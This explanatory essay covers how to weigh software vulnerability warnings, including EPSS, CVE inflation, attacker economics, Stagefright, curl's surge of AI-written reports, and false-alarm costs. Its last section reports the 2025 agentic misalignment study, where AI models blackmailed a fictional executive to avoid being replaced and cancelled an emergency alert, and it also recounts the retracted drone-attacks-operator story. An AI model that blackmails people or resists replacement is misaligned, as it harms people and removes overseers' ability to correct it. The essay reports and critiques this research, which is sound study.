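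EPSS is a model that estimates how likely a flaw is to be exploited. Empirical Security, which helps build it, gives the version released in June 2026 a score of 0.633, on a scale where random guessing scores about 0.025 and perfect ranking scores 1. But *Conflicting Scores, Confusing Signals* (2025), by Koscinski and colleagues, found that fewer than 20% of the flaws in CISA's catalogue had ever had an EPSS estimate above 50% before they were listed. About 22% had no estimate before attacks became known. These results are compatible, since they come from different versions of EPSS and a model can rank flaws well while giving nearly all of them a low probability. EPSS can help a company decide what to fix first, but a low estimate doesn't show that a flaw is safe to ignore.

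### CVE numbers as proof of impact

Academic researchers also tend to treat a CVE number as evidence that their work matters. Schloegel and colleagues found that 18.7% of papers at the four leading security conferences mentioned a CVE in 2020–2024, up from 10.7% in 2010–2014. At one 2024 conference, 19 papers with public reviews claimed CVEs of their own. For at least five of them, the stated reasons for acceptance included the CVEs as a sign of an impactful vulnerability.

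Maintainers had fixed 63% of the 1,803 claimed flaws and confirmed another 3%. But a fix shows only that the maintainer agreed there was something to repair, and the study did not check whether anyone had used the flaws in an attack.

The weak claims often didn't explain how an attack would work. Some researchers sent maintainers the raw output of a testing tool without saying what an attacker could do with the fault. One reported flaw was that a function passed its input to the system as a command, which was the function's purpose. The developers of another product rejected reports because the attacker needed administrator credentials, the same objection AMD raised in 2018. One attack worked only if the user first installed a malicious Android app despite the system's warnings.

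Organizations that assign CVE numbers to flaws in other people's software issued nearly all of the CVEs that maintainers opposed. Companies that number flaws in their own products issued almost none, because they check a report before assigning a number. But they can also decline to number a real flaw that embarrasses them, so the low figure doesn't prove better judgement.

Schloegel and colleagues also surveyed 103 reviewers and authors. Many misunderstood what a CVE number means and said they preferred papers to report CVE numbers, although they showed no sign of unconscious bias when judging papers. Researchers have a reason to collect CVE numbers if reviewers say they want them. One paper claimed 71 CVEs, of which 37 were for software that seemed abandoned.

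### Why most flaws go unused

In *Where Do All the Attacks Go?* (2011), Dinei Florêncio and Cormac Herley of Microsoft Research asked why most internet users come to no harm each year even though many are easy to attack. They argued that an attacker who targets people in large numbers must profit on average. Knowing the name of someone's dog may occasionally get an attacker into that person's bank account, but finding out the dog names of a million people costs more than the accounts would bring in.

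A simple formula shows how this works:

expected profit = N × (p × v − c) − F

N is the number of targets, p the chance of success with each, v the value of a success, c the cost of trying one target, and F the cost of developing the attack.

Suppose a thief uses an attack like POODLE on café Wi-Fi. Each attempt takes $30 worth of time and succeeds half the time, and a stolen account is worth $20. The thief loses $20 per attempt on average, and attacking more people increases the loss. A phishing email might fool one person in 10,000, but if each email costs a tenth of a cent to send, a million of them bring in $2,000 and cost $1,000. These figures are invented, but they show why a much less reliable attack can make more money.

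For a spy, even a single target may have an enormous v. Flame's makers could justify a very large F because they wanted something phishing couldn't provide. Florêncio and Herley's argument applies to mass crime, so it is a poor reason to dismiss a flaw that would interest a government.

In April 2026 the AI company Anthropic gave a group of large American firms early access to Claude Mythos Preview, a model good at finding software flaws, under Project Glasswing. The firms began to disclose far more flaws in their products. If attackers used whatever flaws became available, attacks should have risen too.

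Mosk found no sign that attackers exploited more flaws after the Glasswing launch. The Glasswing firms' disclosures rose by at least two thirds relative to those of other large firms outside China, and so did the number of their flaws with public exploit code. But both before and after the launch, attackers used about 6.5 of each month's newly disclosed flaws within three months. The additional flaws were as dangerous as the earlier ones according to their EPSS scores, which estimate how likely a flaw is to be exploited. Mosk says this would be expected if attackers have limited capacity and choose the flaws with the best return. His counts are large enough to rule out a doubling of attacks, but too small to rule out a moderate rise.

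VulnCheck's figures show the same pattern for the whole market. Garrity (2026), in *State of Exploitation 1H-2026*, reports that attackers exploited about 200 CVEs within 31 days of publication in the first half of 2026, much as in 2024 and 2025, although the number of published CVEs had grown sharply. The ratio of newly exploited flaws to newly published ones fell from 2.7% in late 2023 to 1.4%. Attackers had exploited 14 of 1,061 flaws found with the help of AI, or 1.3%, close to the ordinary rate.

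The share is therefore falling mostly because flaws are being found faster, and defenders still face as many attacks as before. Garrity also warns that evidence of attacks often appears long after a flaw is published, so the latest figures may rise.

### A warning that cannot be proved wrong

Attacker economics can explain why nobody has used a flaw, but it can't prove that nobody will. Herley argues in *Unfalsifiability of security claims* (2016) that a successful attack shows a system is insecure, but no observation can show that it is secure. A flaw with no known attacks in ten years could still be exploited tomorrow, or could already have been exploited without anyone noticing.

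This gives people who warn about flaws an advantage over people who doubt the warnings. A vendor who calls an attack impossible can quickly be proved wrong, but a researcher who says attackers could exploit a flaw never can, because that claim has no deadline. Herley argued that defences pile up as a result, because each newly imagined attack is a reason to add one and nothing that happens afterwards counts as a reason to remove it.

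The last part isn't always true in practice. Canonical, for example, dropped a redundant layer of Spectre protection without having to prove that an attack was impossible.

A warning becomes testable when it includes a time and an outcome. SerNet predicted that exploits for Badlock would appear soon after the details came out, and people could later see that no public ones had. EPSS estimates the chance of exploitation within 30 days, so researchers can compare its estimates with what happened. Claims like "Attackers could take over millions of devices", or a vendor's reply that the attack is "theoretical", can't be tested this way because they don't specify a date or an attacker.

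### Microsoft's forecasts

Since 2008, Microsoft has published an Exploitability Index with its patches. The index rates how likely someone is to exploit each flaw in the following 30 days. It also has a rating for flaws that attackers are already using, but a fair test of the forecasts has to leave these out because rating them requires no prediction.

The accuracy of such an index is hard to measure because so few flaws are exploited. Koscinski and colleagues studied 600 flaws from Microsoft's monthly patch releases and found only 13 in CISA's catalogue of known exploited flaws. A forecaster who called exploitation unlikely every time would have been right about 98% of them but missed all 13. A better test is the share of exploited flaws that had been rated unlikely to be exploited, but with only 13 cases, one or two different ratings would change that share a lot.

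*Predictive Exposure and Cryptographic Readiness* (2026) adds that the index, CVSS, EPSS and a fourth rating system agreed only weakly about these 600 flaws. Only five flaws ranked in the top 100 in all four. A company's choice of system can therefore decide which flaws it fixes first, but the disagreement doesn't show which system was right.

Researchers in an earlier study, described by Bullough and colleagues, treated certain ratings on Microsoft's index as a sign that a private proof of concept existed. By that measure, 6.2% of the flaws in their data had one, while Symantec had seen attacks on 1.3%. The first figure would have missed private exploits for other companies' software, since Microsoft rates only its own products. The ratings seem to have reflected whether an exploit was feasible more than whether criminals would use one.

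None of these figures shows that Microsoft's reassurances are unusually reliable. Attackers ignore most flaws, so a vendor who doubts every report will usually be right. A better test is whether the vendor can identify the few flaws that attackers will use.

### Stagefright

In July 2015, Joshua Drake of the security company Zimperium announced a group of flaws in Stagefright, the part of Google's Android that handles audio and video. An attacker who knew a phone number could send a message with a malicious video, and on many phones the software would process it before the owner opened anything. Zimperium estimated that 950 million devices were vulnerable.

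Google had already accepted Drake's fixes for the flaws, but said that most Android devices had protections that made exploitation difficult. One was address space layout randomisation, which puts a program's code at an unpredictable place in memory so that an attacker doesn't know where to direct the program. Android also ran the media software in a sandbox, a restricted environment meant to limit the damage from an attack.

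Part of that defence turned out to be weak. In September 2015 Project Zero, Google's security research team, published an exploit for one of the flaws on a Nexus phone. The relevant code could be in only 256 places, and Android restarted the media software whenever a wrong guess crashed it, so an attacker could keep guessing. In 2016 NorthBit, an Israeli company, demonstrated a faster method that first extracted the code's location from the phone.

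But the expected wave of attacks didn't come. Böck marks Stagefright "No" for use in attacks, and in 2017 Adrian Ludwig, then head of Android security, said Google still had no confirmed case of anyone using it against a user. Google had a commercial interest in saying so, but it also knew more about what was happening on Android phones than almost anyone else.

Google was therefore apparently right about the outcome, although it was too confident about the obstacle. Android phones differed so much that an exploit for one model often failed on another, while criminals could persuade people to install malicious apps on almost any of them. The flaw would have been more useful to a spy targeting one person's phone, and the owner might never have noticed the attack.

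Google's response was better than its argument that the flaws were "difficult to exploit". It fixed them and began releasing monthly security updates for its Nexus phones. Owners of phones whose makers never passed the fixes on were worst off. The argument was little comfort to them, because their phones would stay vulnerable while exploits improved.

### Five questions to ask about a flaw

The cases so far suggest five questions that someone can ask before any attacks are known:

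1. What position does the attacker need? Attacking any machine on the internet is easier than intercepting one company's traffic or becoming an administrator first.
2. How reliably does the attack work, and can the attacker try again after a failure?
3. Does the attacker have an easier way to get the same thing?
4. Who would profit, and how much could they afford to spend?
5. Will the obstacle last? Permission checks may hold for years, but computing gets cheaper and a secret method can leak or be found again.

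The table applies the questions to eight cases, as things stood when each warning came out.

| Case | Position needed | Reliability | Easier route | Who would profit | Will the obstacle last? | Documented use |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SambaCry | Network access and permission to write to a folder | High | None as direct | Ordinary criminals | No real obstacle on exposed machines | Yes, within about a week |
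| Badlock | Between an administrator and a server | Must wait for a login | Yes, on networks that didn't sign their traffic | Intruders already inside | Only until an intruder controls a suitable device | None known |
| POODLE | On the victim's network, with a script in the browser | About 256 requests per byte | Yes, phishing | A thief after one account | Yes, for mass crime | None known |
| AMD's Masterkey | Administrator access | Confirmed in tests | Yes, on most home computers | Spies, or a dishonest cloud administrator | Not against someone who is already an administrator | None known |
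| CUPS | Able to reach the printing service | Someone must print to the fake printer | Usually | An intruder in an office | Yes on servers, less so in offices | Attempts, but no known case of a command running |
| Stagefright | A phone number | Low per attempt, but repeatable | Yes, malicious apps | Mostly spies | No, researchers weakened it within months | None confirmed |
| Meltdown | An ordinary program on the same computer | Very high | Not on a shared server | Criminals or spies renting server space | No, without the patch | None known |
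| MD5 signatures | Between a victim and the update service | High once the forgery exists | Few, for a signature Windows would trust | A state | No, the computation kept getting cheaper | Yes, Flame |

For SambaCry, the answers to all five questions favor the attacker. The doubts about POODLE were justified because the attack took a lot of work, the attacker had better options and the reward was small. These conditions reinforce each other, and no likely improvement in technology would have changed all of them.

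The MD5 attack required rare expertise and a position that was hard to obtain, but it mattered more that a state could get both and that the attack was becoming easier. Microsoft had played down the danger in 2008. People had similarly called the weaknesses in WEP, an early form of Wi-Fi encryption, and PPTP, a Microsoft protocol for private networks, theoretical before usable attack tools appeared.

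For Meltdown, the answers to the test's questions suggest that attackers would target shared servers, but nobody has documented such an attack, perhaps because the flaw was patched quickly. Readers can use the questions to identify a flaw that someone would want to use, but not to predict what happens once defenders respond.

Hindsight may also have shaped these questions, since it is easy to find ones that fit eight cases whose outcomes are already known. A proper trial would have several people answer the questions for a few hundred new flaws on the day each was published, without knowing of any attacks. Researchers could compare the answers with the exploitation catalogues two years later. If the answers predicted attacks no better than EPSS, they would still help to explain a decision, but nobody should rely on them to make it.

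### Not urgent is not the same as not worth fixing

The base rate usually supports the modest claim that attackers won't use a flaw this week. Refusing to fix the flaw relies on a stronger claim, that it will stay unattractive to attackers for as long as the product is in use, which may be decades. Vendors and their critics often argue as if the two claims were the same.

Many of the sensible doubters questioned how dangerous a flaw was but still supported fixing it. Ullrich told people to install the Badlock patch, and Espressif and AMD released fixes while playing down the danger. In each case the doubt affected the schedule and the tone of the announcement, but customers still got the fix.

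Government guidance makes a similar distinction by setting different deadlines. *To Patch or Not to Patch* (Nurse, 2025) cites Australian advice to patch services exposed to the internet within two weeks, or within 48 hours if an exploit exists. The 48-hour deadline is strict, given how few flaws with public exploit code are ever used in attacks, but services that anyone can reach are also the easiest to attack. Garrity describes a CISA directive that recommends patching in as little as three days if there is evidence of exploitation, attackers can automate the attack, the damage would be severe, or the system is publicly exposed.

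Organisations that run software can also doubt a warning for too long. Nurse says the main reasons they don't patch include a belief that nobody will exploit the flaw, a shortage of staff, and bad experiences with faulty updates. In May 2017 WannaCry reportedly left at least 45 hospital groups in England's National Health Service unable to use their computers. Microsoft had released the patch two months earlier. Britain's National Audit Office concluded that basic precautions, including patching, could have prevented the attack or at least limited it.

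A vendor also has reason to say no because it pays for the repair, while its customers suffer most of the harm from any attack. Nurse cites a study that found vendors released patches faster when the public learned of a flaw at the same time they did. The study is old, but it suggests that some of the delay after private reports came more from vendors' priorities than from technical difficulty.

A vendor's refusal to fix a reported flaw is easiest to defend when the behaviour is the product's purpose, as with the function that was supposed to run commands, or when a fix would break something valuable and customers can avoid the risk in another way. The hardest refusals to defend are those where the vendor admits the flaw but relies on an obstacle to attackers that is getting weaker. After the forged certificate of 2008, Microsoft had more than three years to stop using MD5 in its licensing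 service before Flame was discovered.

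## What false alarms cost

Microsoft's delay over MD5 shows that doubting a warning can do harm, but so can acting on every warning. A false alarm wastes the time of everyone who responds and can draw them away from worse problems. The fix may itself cause damage, and people may take the next warning less seriously. Researchers have measured some of these harms, but the evidence for others is little more than professional opinion.

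### Wasted work at the curl project

The curl project maintains free software that other programs use to send and fetch data over the internet. Daniel Stenberg, who founded and still leads the project, writes in *The pressure* that curl has perhaps 30 billion installations, including in phones, cars and televisions.

In April 2019 the project started a bug bounty, which paid people for reporting security flaws. It paid out more than $100,000 and confirmed 87 vulnerabilities. For years, more than 15% of the reports described real flaws. Then people began submitting reports written by AI models, and many of these described flaws that didn't exist. In 2025 the confirmed share fell below 5%, so the team had to read more than 20 reports, instead of six or seven, to find one real flaw.

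Stenberg (2025) wrote in *From suspicion to published curl CVE* that checking a report took anything from hours to several days and usually involved several of the security team's seven members. Suppose two people spend three hours each on every report. The team would spend about 40 hours for each real flaw at the old rate, when about 15% of reports were real, and 120 hours if only 5% were.

Stenberg tried to discourage the invented reports before he ended the bounty on January 31, 2026. According to LWN, a news site for Linux developers, he asked submitters to disclose any use of AI, but only the first three or four did so honestly. He banned offenders, but they could open new accounts the next day. Shaming them in public helped a little. In the bounty's last month, seven reports arrived within sixteen hours, according to ITPro's *A torrent of AI slop submissions forced an open source project*.

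It's hard to say how much ending the bounty achieved. Reports fell at first, but curl had also moved its reporting to a different website, and it moved back on 1 March. By April the invented reports had nearly stopped. Elektroniktidningen's *New problem* reports that Stenberg gave most of the credit to better AI tools, and that the maintainers of three other free software projects, glibc, Vim and Node.js, backed up his account. Ending curl's bounty can't explain a change that other projects noticed too.

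The workload kept growing anyway. By late May curl was receiving more than one report a day, four to five times as many as in 2024, and the reports were better than ever. The project refused all vulnerability reports throughout July, a break Stenberg announced in *curl summer of bliss* (2026). His weekly report of 24 October 2026 described a stretch of about ten new reports a day.

Most of these reports were accurate, but few of them mattered. Stenberg (2026) complained in *Do minor curl vulnerabilities in the open* that AI models find strange combinations of options that no real program is likely to use. They also find faults that any developer would notice at once because they would occur every time. The project can't simply refuse to give such a flaw a CVE number, because the CVE program allows appeals and someone else would then issue the number.

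Once a flaw has a CVE number, security teams around the world start checking and updating their systems. Stenberg points out in *a CVE dispute* that the curl project doesn't do this work and hardly sees it. A true report of a harmless flaw can waste the time of everyone who runs the software, not just the few maintainers who would reject an invented report.

### Attention taken from worse problems

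At curl, vulnerability reports take precedence over all other work, and in May Stenberg was spending almost all his days on them. The reports clearly took him away from other work, but this doesn't show that a worse problem went unsolved as a result.

For companies that run software, the evidence is mostly opinion, such as Gorelik's complaint that Badlock distracted IT teams. But Gee (2015) describes a case in *Why I hate named vulnerabilities*. His company, Pen Test Partners, tested a website whose administrators had dealt with POODLE, a famous attack on the SSL 3.0 protocol, by turning SSL 3.0 off. They had left on the older SSL 2.0, which proved more dangerous a year later when the DROWN attack exploited it.

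Gee can't show that POODLE's publicity was to blame, though. The administrators might have ignored SSL 2.0 anyway, as the owners of millions of other servers did, and without POODLE they might have left SSL 3.0 on too. He also complains more broadly that the attention a flaw gets depends on how well its finder promotes it. The Windows flaw that the Conficker worm used to infect many computers gave attackers full control, but it had no name or website, only the number MS08-067.

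Nurse cites an industry survey in which 72% of respondents had left patches uninstalled because they found it hard to decide which to install first. Exaggerated warnings make that decision harder, but the figure doesn't show how much of the difficulty comes from such warnings.

### Harm done by the remedy

The evidence that remedies can do harm is better. The defences against Spectre and Meltdown slowed some servers, and the Badlock update cut some machines off from their domain controllers. Nurse describes a far more expensive failure in 2024, when a faulty update to CrowdStrike's security software crashed computers at hospitals, airlines and banks. One estimate put the cost at $5.4 billion in the United States alone.

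CrowdStrike wasn't responding to a false alarm, so that sum isn't a cost of hype, but it does show how much damage a bad update can do when it reaches many machines at once. An urgent warning makes such damage more likely, because administrators who would normally test a patch on a few computers may install it everywhere on the first day. In another survey that Nurse cites, over half of the professionals believed that a badly executed patch posed a greater risk of instability than a data breach did. That risk may be worth taking if attackers are using the flaw, but rushing a patch after a false alarm brings no benefit to justify it.

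### Lower trust in the next warning

Weather forecasters have long worried that false alarms teach people to ignore warnings, and researchers have tested whether they do. About three in four tornado warnings in the United States are false alarms, and about the same proportion of the named flaws on Böck's list have no documented attacks. If people learn to ignore tornado warnings, more of them should die when a tornado comes.

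In *False Alarms, Tornado Warnings, and Tornado Casualties* (2009), the economists Simmons and Sutter found that tornadoes killed and injured more people in areas of the United States where a larger share of warnings proved false. Their regression used casualties from 1986 onwards and accounted for how often tornadoes struck, how strong they were and how much warning people had.

The study's main strength is that it measures deaths and injuries rather than what people say they would do. But areas with many false alarms may differ in ways the regression didn't control for, and casualty figures can't show why people failed to take shelter.

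Lim, Liu and Egnoto (2019), in *Cry Wolf Effect?*, compared people's guesses about how many warnings were false with official records. They ran four online surveys in 12 southeastern states in the summer of 2016, kept 4,049 responses, and used each person's postcode to look up five years of records for the county. On average, 87–88% of the warnings in a participant's county had been false, but participants guessed 39%. Their guesses were unrelated to the true figure where they lived, with correlations of 0.013 and 0.009 (0 means no relationship).

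The actual false alarm rate also did not predict whether people said they had taken shelter or done anything else to protect themselves. People who believed that false alarms were common were slightly more likely to report acting, with the odds rising by just under 1% for each percentage point increase in the rate they perceived. When asked how they would respond after a false alarm, 44% agreed that they would be more critical of future warnings, but 58% agreed that they would be more likely to listen and follow directions. Relief and gratitude were the feelings that increased most when a tornado did not appear.

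The surveys rely on people's own accounts, and someone who ignored a warning may not admit it. They also included few people with accurate warnings for comparison, since about 30% of participants lived in counties where every warning had been false.

Other results are mixed too. According to Lim and colleagues, LeClerc and Joslyn found in 2015 that lowering the false alarm rate didn't significantly change compliance with winter weather warnings, though this doesn't show that a very high rate is harmless. An earlier survey of 804 people also found that residents couldn't judge their local rate, yet those in counties with more false alarms were less likely to take protective action. False alarms probably weaken the response to tornado warnings in some circumstances, but not every study finds this effect.

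Administrators are probably more sensitive to false alarms than these residents. They handle warnings all the time, install the patches themselves, and may resent losing a weekend to a flaw that turned out not to matter. Lim and colleagues also cite experiments in which people responded to alarms in proportion to how likely they thought the danger was, and administrators can more easily notice how often warnings come true. But they can also read the technical details, so they may stop trusting one company's announcements without ignoring everyone else's.

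Executives are more like the residents, because they hear about a flaw in the news and seldom learn how it turned out. Gee warned in 2015 of "vulnerability fatigue" in boardrooms. His only evidence was the website that still ran SSL 2.0, and that doesn't show what its owners' board thought.

### When acting still pays

Most warnings can be false and still be worth acting on. Let p be the share of warnings that are real, L the loss that acting would avoid, and C the cost of acting. On average, acting pays when

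p × L > C

Attackers used 9 of the 34 named flaws on Böck's list, or 26%. If acting on a warning costs 1 and an attack would cost 20, the expected saving is 9/34 × 20 = 5.3. Acting is no longer worthwhile if it costs more than 5.3, or if it costs 1 and fewer than one warning in 20 is real. The table repeats the calculation with shares from the studies by Mosk and by Allodi and Massacci.

| Kind of flaw | Share used in attacks | Expected saving if L is 20 | Worth a cost of 1? |
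|---|---|---|---|
| A recent CVE about which nothing else is known | 1.4–2.4% | 0.3–0.5 | No |
| A flaw with a published proof of concept | 4.1% | 0.8 | No |
| A named flaw on Böck's list | 26% | 5.3 | Yes |
| A flaw whose exploit criminals sell in kits | 76% | 15.2 | Yes |

This calculation assumes that if attackers used a flaw, acting on it would have prevented a loss. But a flaw counts as used if attackers exploited it against anyone, even if they would never have exploited it against the company deciding whether to patch. The patch may also come too late or fix only part of the problem.

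Suppose attackers would hit only one unpatched company in 100, which is reasonable because Kenna found that few exploited flaws are used more widely than that. The expected saving then falls from 5.3 to 0.053, and acting is worthwhile only if the loss would be at least 378 times the cost. A patch that takes one person a day would have to prevent a loss worth about a year and a half of that person's work. Serious break-ins can easily cost more. Equifax, an American credit agency that failed to install an available patch in 2017, exposed the data of 147 million people and reached a $700 million settlement.

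The true share of named flaws that attackers use may be higher than 9 in 34, because some attacks leave no record. Companies also rarely choose between patching now and never patching. If a company would install the fix with next month's updates anyway, C is only the extra cost of hurrying, and L is only the loss from attacks before then.

### The cost of silence

Anyone deciding whether to issue a warning also has to consider what happens without it. With the original figures, acting on all 34 warnings costs 34 and avoids losses of 9 × 20 = 180. Without the warnings, the total loss would be 146 greater. A researcher who warned only when certain of an attack would raise no false alarms but might miss most of the nine real attacks.

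Extra warnings can do more harm than they seem to, because false ones reduce trust. Suppose researchers issue another 34 warnings, all false, and everyone acts on them, wasting 34 units of work. If a fifth of the audience then ignores the next 34 warnings, nine of which are real, the benefit of those warnings falls from 146 units to 117. That loss of 29 is nearly as large as the wasted work. The one-fifth is invented, and we can't get a real figure for administrators from the tornado studies.

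The Christian Science Monitor's *Tornado watchers are missing more storms, giving shorter notice* reported that American forecasters had raised their threshold for issuing a warning to reduce false alarms, and as a result missed more tornadoes and gave people less time to take cover. Simmons told the newspaper that reducing false alarms had merit despite these risks. But Lim and colleagues cite a 2015 study in which both false alarms and missed tornadoes lowered trust in the National Weather Service.

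A warning can also come too early. Black and Ashley (2011) cite research in which tornado warnings up to about 15 minutes ahead reduced casualties, while earlier warnings were associated with more deaths than no warning at all. This may be because people decide the warning was a false alarm if no tornado arrives soon. These times don't apply to software, but Badlock's three weeks of notice also left people waiting with nothing to install.

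Researchers couldn't report flaws to the curl project for a month during its July break. Stenberg (2026) called the break "fine" in *What the bliss taught us*. His weekly report of 8 August 2026 adds that the expected rush of reports didn't come afterward. The project received seven in the first week, one of which was a confirmed flaw of low severity.

One quiet month isn't strong evidence that the break was safe. Since 2021 the project has published only three flaws it rated high, about one every two years, so it would probably have got through any given month without missing a serious report. The third, CVE-2026-92392, was already in the code during the break. If someone had found it in July, the project would not have accepted the report until August.

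The project fixed that flaw on 14 October, along with 21 less serious ones. Some people had urged Stenberg to ignore reports written with AI. He replied in *ignore the slop* (2026) that every report from the previous few months had involved AI to some extent. If the project had followed their advice, it would presumably have missed its worst flaw in years.

### Warnings that do less damage

The announcement of CVE-2026-92392 was fairly restrained. A week before the fix, Stenberg wrote in *Twenty-two pending curl vulnerabilities* (2026) that the next release would come early because of a flaw rated high, and that only two others had received that rating since 2021. He kept the details secret until the fix was out, then explained the flaw in *A UAF turned RCE* (2026). Like OpenSSL in 2022, he could have said more in advance about what position an attacker would need to be in to exploit the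 flaw.

The full account did include the preconditions for an attack. According to Root.cz's *Curl má chybu v nahrávání dat přes HTTP/2*, a program must upload about 135 kilobytes to the attacker's server over HTTP/2, a common web protocol, and the server's certificate must pass the program's checks. The finder ran code on the uploading computer, but this requires exact knowledge of how the program was built and arranged in memory, and the developers expected most real attacks to end in a crash. With these details, an administrator can check whether any program uploads files to servers that an attacker might control.

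Giving a probability lets readers weigh the risk against their own costs. If an attack would cost 20, a company that can patch for 1 should do so at a 10% chance of attack. A factory that would have to stop production to install the patch, at a cost of 5, should wait until the chance exceeds 25%. Anyone who tells both to patch immediately is making that choice for them. Lim and colleagues cite a similar argument about weather, that a yes-or-no forecast contains a hidden assumption about how many false alarms people will tolerate.

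Severity labels are unreliable, partly because finders exaggerate severity. Stenberg says it is "basically unheard of" for a researcher to understate a problem, and the curl team could quickly rate over 90% of recent submissions below high. Stenberg helped readers by mentioning the two earlier flaws, because this showed how rarely the project used the "high" label.

Publishing corrections also limits the damage. Since 26 October 2026, curl has asked people to report flaws of low and medium severity in public. In *Scrutinize our assessments*, Stenberg (2026) explains that each report first gets a label marking it as unassessed. The team then replaces this with a severity rating or a label for ordinary bugs, and it will reassess a rejected report if someone objects convincingly. Stenberg admits that handling flaws in public gives attackers slightly longer to exploit them, so the project still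 keeps the more serious ones private.

With this system, anyone who sees the original claim can see the team's verdict in the same place. Tarlogic's correction of its ESP32 warning, by contrast, didn't reach everyone who had read the original headline.

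## The AI blackmail experiment of 2025 and its critics

Some warnings about AI have also failed to hold up when checked. In 2023 Colonel Tucker Hamilton, the US Air Force's chief of AI test and operations, told a conference in Britain about a simulated drone tasked with finding and destroying missile sites. A human had to approve each strike. According to PolitiFact's *US Air Force didn’t conduct AI simulation*, Hamilton said that training had reinforced the drone's preference for destroying the sites, so it attacked the operator who withheld approval. He said that after more training stopped it from doing that, it destroyed the operator's communication tower.

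The story spread widely, under headlines such as TWZ's *Artificial Intelligence Enabled Drone Went Full Terminator In Air Force Test*. On 2 June the Royal Aeronautical Society, which hosted the conference, added a correction to its website. Hamilton now said that he "mis-spoke" and that the simulation was a thought experiment from outside the military. "We've never run that experiment," he said, as quoted in Full Fact's *The US Air Force has denied that an AI-powered drone ‘attacked’ operators*. His story was therefore not evidence that a drone had behaved as he described, although a badly trained one might.

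Two years later Anthropic reported that its AI model Claude had blackmailed a fictional executive who planned to replace it. Anthropic had run the experiment hundreds of times and published the code, although the result sounded like another Terminator story.

### An invented company and a hidden affair

Anthropic first described the blackmail behaviour in the system card for Claude Opus 4, the document that reports the model's safety tests. Entrepreneur's *New AI Model Will Likely Blackmail You* gives the model's blackmail rate in testing as 84%. In June 2025, researchers from Anthropic and several other institutions published *Agentic Misalignment*, a larger study of 16 models from several developers.

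A language model only produces text, but developers can turn it into an agent by connecting it to tools, such as a program that sends email. *Good Models, Bad Choices*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, describes how the researchers put such agents under pressure:

1. They invented a company and let the model read its email and send messages of its own.
2. They gave the model the goal of promoting American industrial competitiveness.
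3. They showed it emails revealing that the company was "embracing a global perspective" and would immediately replace the model with an updated version.
4. Other emails revealed that the executive in charge of the replacement, Kyle, was hiding an extramarital affair.
5. The model also learned that the company's other decision makers were unavailable, and that writing to them wouldn't change their minds.

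The model could accept the replacement, look for some other response, or threaten to expose Kyle. Blackmail was only an implied option. Before acting, each model wrote a chain of thought, a passage that works through the problem. In its chain of thought, Grok 3 Beta described using the affair as "risky and unethical" and then recommended it.

The researchers had another model, Claude Sonnet 3.7, judge whether each response was attempted blackmail. A separate program checked the email addresses and searched for threatening words. A response counted as blackmail only if it passed both checks.

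In a more extreme scenario from the study, the executive was trapped in a server room with lethal heat and too little oxygen, and the model could cancel the automatic alert that was about to summon the emergency services. Most of the table's figures come from the study's charts, as reproduced by Simon Willison, a programmer who writes about AI. Each rate in the charts is based on 100 runs. The blackmail rate for Gemini 2.5 Flash comes from Nolan (2025), *Leading AI models show up to 96% blackmail rate*, and the figures for the last three models come from iAfrica.

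| Model | Blackmailed the executive | Cancelled the emergency alert |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4 | 96% | 65% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 96% | 83% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 95% | 90% |
| GPT-4.1 | 80% | 54% |
| Grok 3 Beta | 80% | 85% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 79% | 94% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 12%, in a modified test | Not in the chart |
| o3 | 9%, in a modified test | Not in the chart |
| o4-mini | 1%, in a modified test | Not in the chart |

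The two OpenAI models at the bottom, o3 and o4-mini, misunderstood the original prompts and made up details. The researchers left them out of the main results and adjusted the test for them, so their low rates aren't directly comparable with the others.

Claude Opus 4 chose blackmail in 96 of 100 runs, so its true rate on that prompt is probably between 90% and 98%. But all 100 runs repeat the same situation, so this range can't be used to predict how the model would behave in a different one. The second scenario suggests that the details matter a lot. Among the six models with results for both scenarios, DeepSeek-R1 had the lowest blackmail rate and the highest rate of cancelling the alert, while Claude Opus 4 dropped from joint first to fifth, so a single ranking of the models by dangerousness can't explain both sets of results.

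### Controls and admitted limits

The researchers also ran versions without any threat to the model or its goal, and with one exception, the models behaved harmlessly. In the control for the emergency scenario, the model had no reason to want the executive dead, and the chart excludes models that still cancelled the alert in more than 1% of those runs. These controls show that the threats in the story affected the models' behavior, and they make it hard to dismiss the results as random errors or as misunderstandings of what the cancel button did.

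The researchers acknowledged, in a passage Nolan quotes, that they "forced models into binary choices between failure and harm". They added that real deployments usually offer more alternatives, so a model would be more likely to find a harmless one. They called the emergency scenario "extremely contrived". Willison quotes their statements that current systems "preferred ethical ways to achieve their goals when possible" and that they were "not aware of instances of this type of agentic misalignment in real-world deployments".

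They also acknowledged a possible "Chekhov's gun" effect, named after the playwright Anton Chekhov's advice that a gun on stage in the first act should go off later in the play. The test's emails put the replacement, the affair and the name of the person responsible close together, and a model trained on human writing may tend to use every detail it is given. In a real inbox, these facts would be buried among thousands of dull messages.

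If the models were only completing a story, they might have treated the situation as fiction. To check this, the researchers told Claude Opus 4 to consider whether it was in a test or in real use. It blackmailed "far more" when its chain of thought described the situation as real. This counts against the idea that the model blackmailed people only because it recognised the scenario as fake.

The comparison is weaker evidence than a proper experiment, however, because the model itself produced the label. When the model follows the drama closely, it may be more likely both to call the situation real and to blackmail, without one causing the other. A stronger test would randomly vary how realistic the emails are and keep the model's options the same.

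### What chimpanzees have to do with it

Researchers at the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, made the most detailed criticism in *Lessons from a Chimp* (Summerfield, Luettgau and colleagues, 2025). The paper compared work on AI "scheming", the covert pursuit of goals that people didn't intend, with attempts in the 1960s and 1970s to teach apes human language.

Those attempts seemed to go well at first. A chimpanzee called Washoe learned 132 signs, and she signed "water bird" when she first saw a swan. The psychologist Herb Terrace hoped for similar success with his own chimpanzee, Nim Chimpsky. But when Terrace recorded every session and counted the signs, he found that the trainers were unconsciously prompting Nim. Nim's longest utterance was 16 signs, mostly a repeated request for an orange. He may simply have learned that making lots of signs got him food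 sooner.

Summerfield and colleagues saw similar weaknesses in the AI research. They said they wanted better evidence because the risks deserved to be taken seriously, and they didn't claim that scheming was impossible or even unlikely. Some of their objections apply to the blackmail study more than others.

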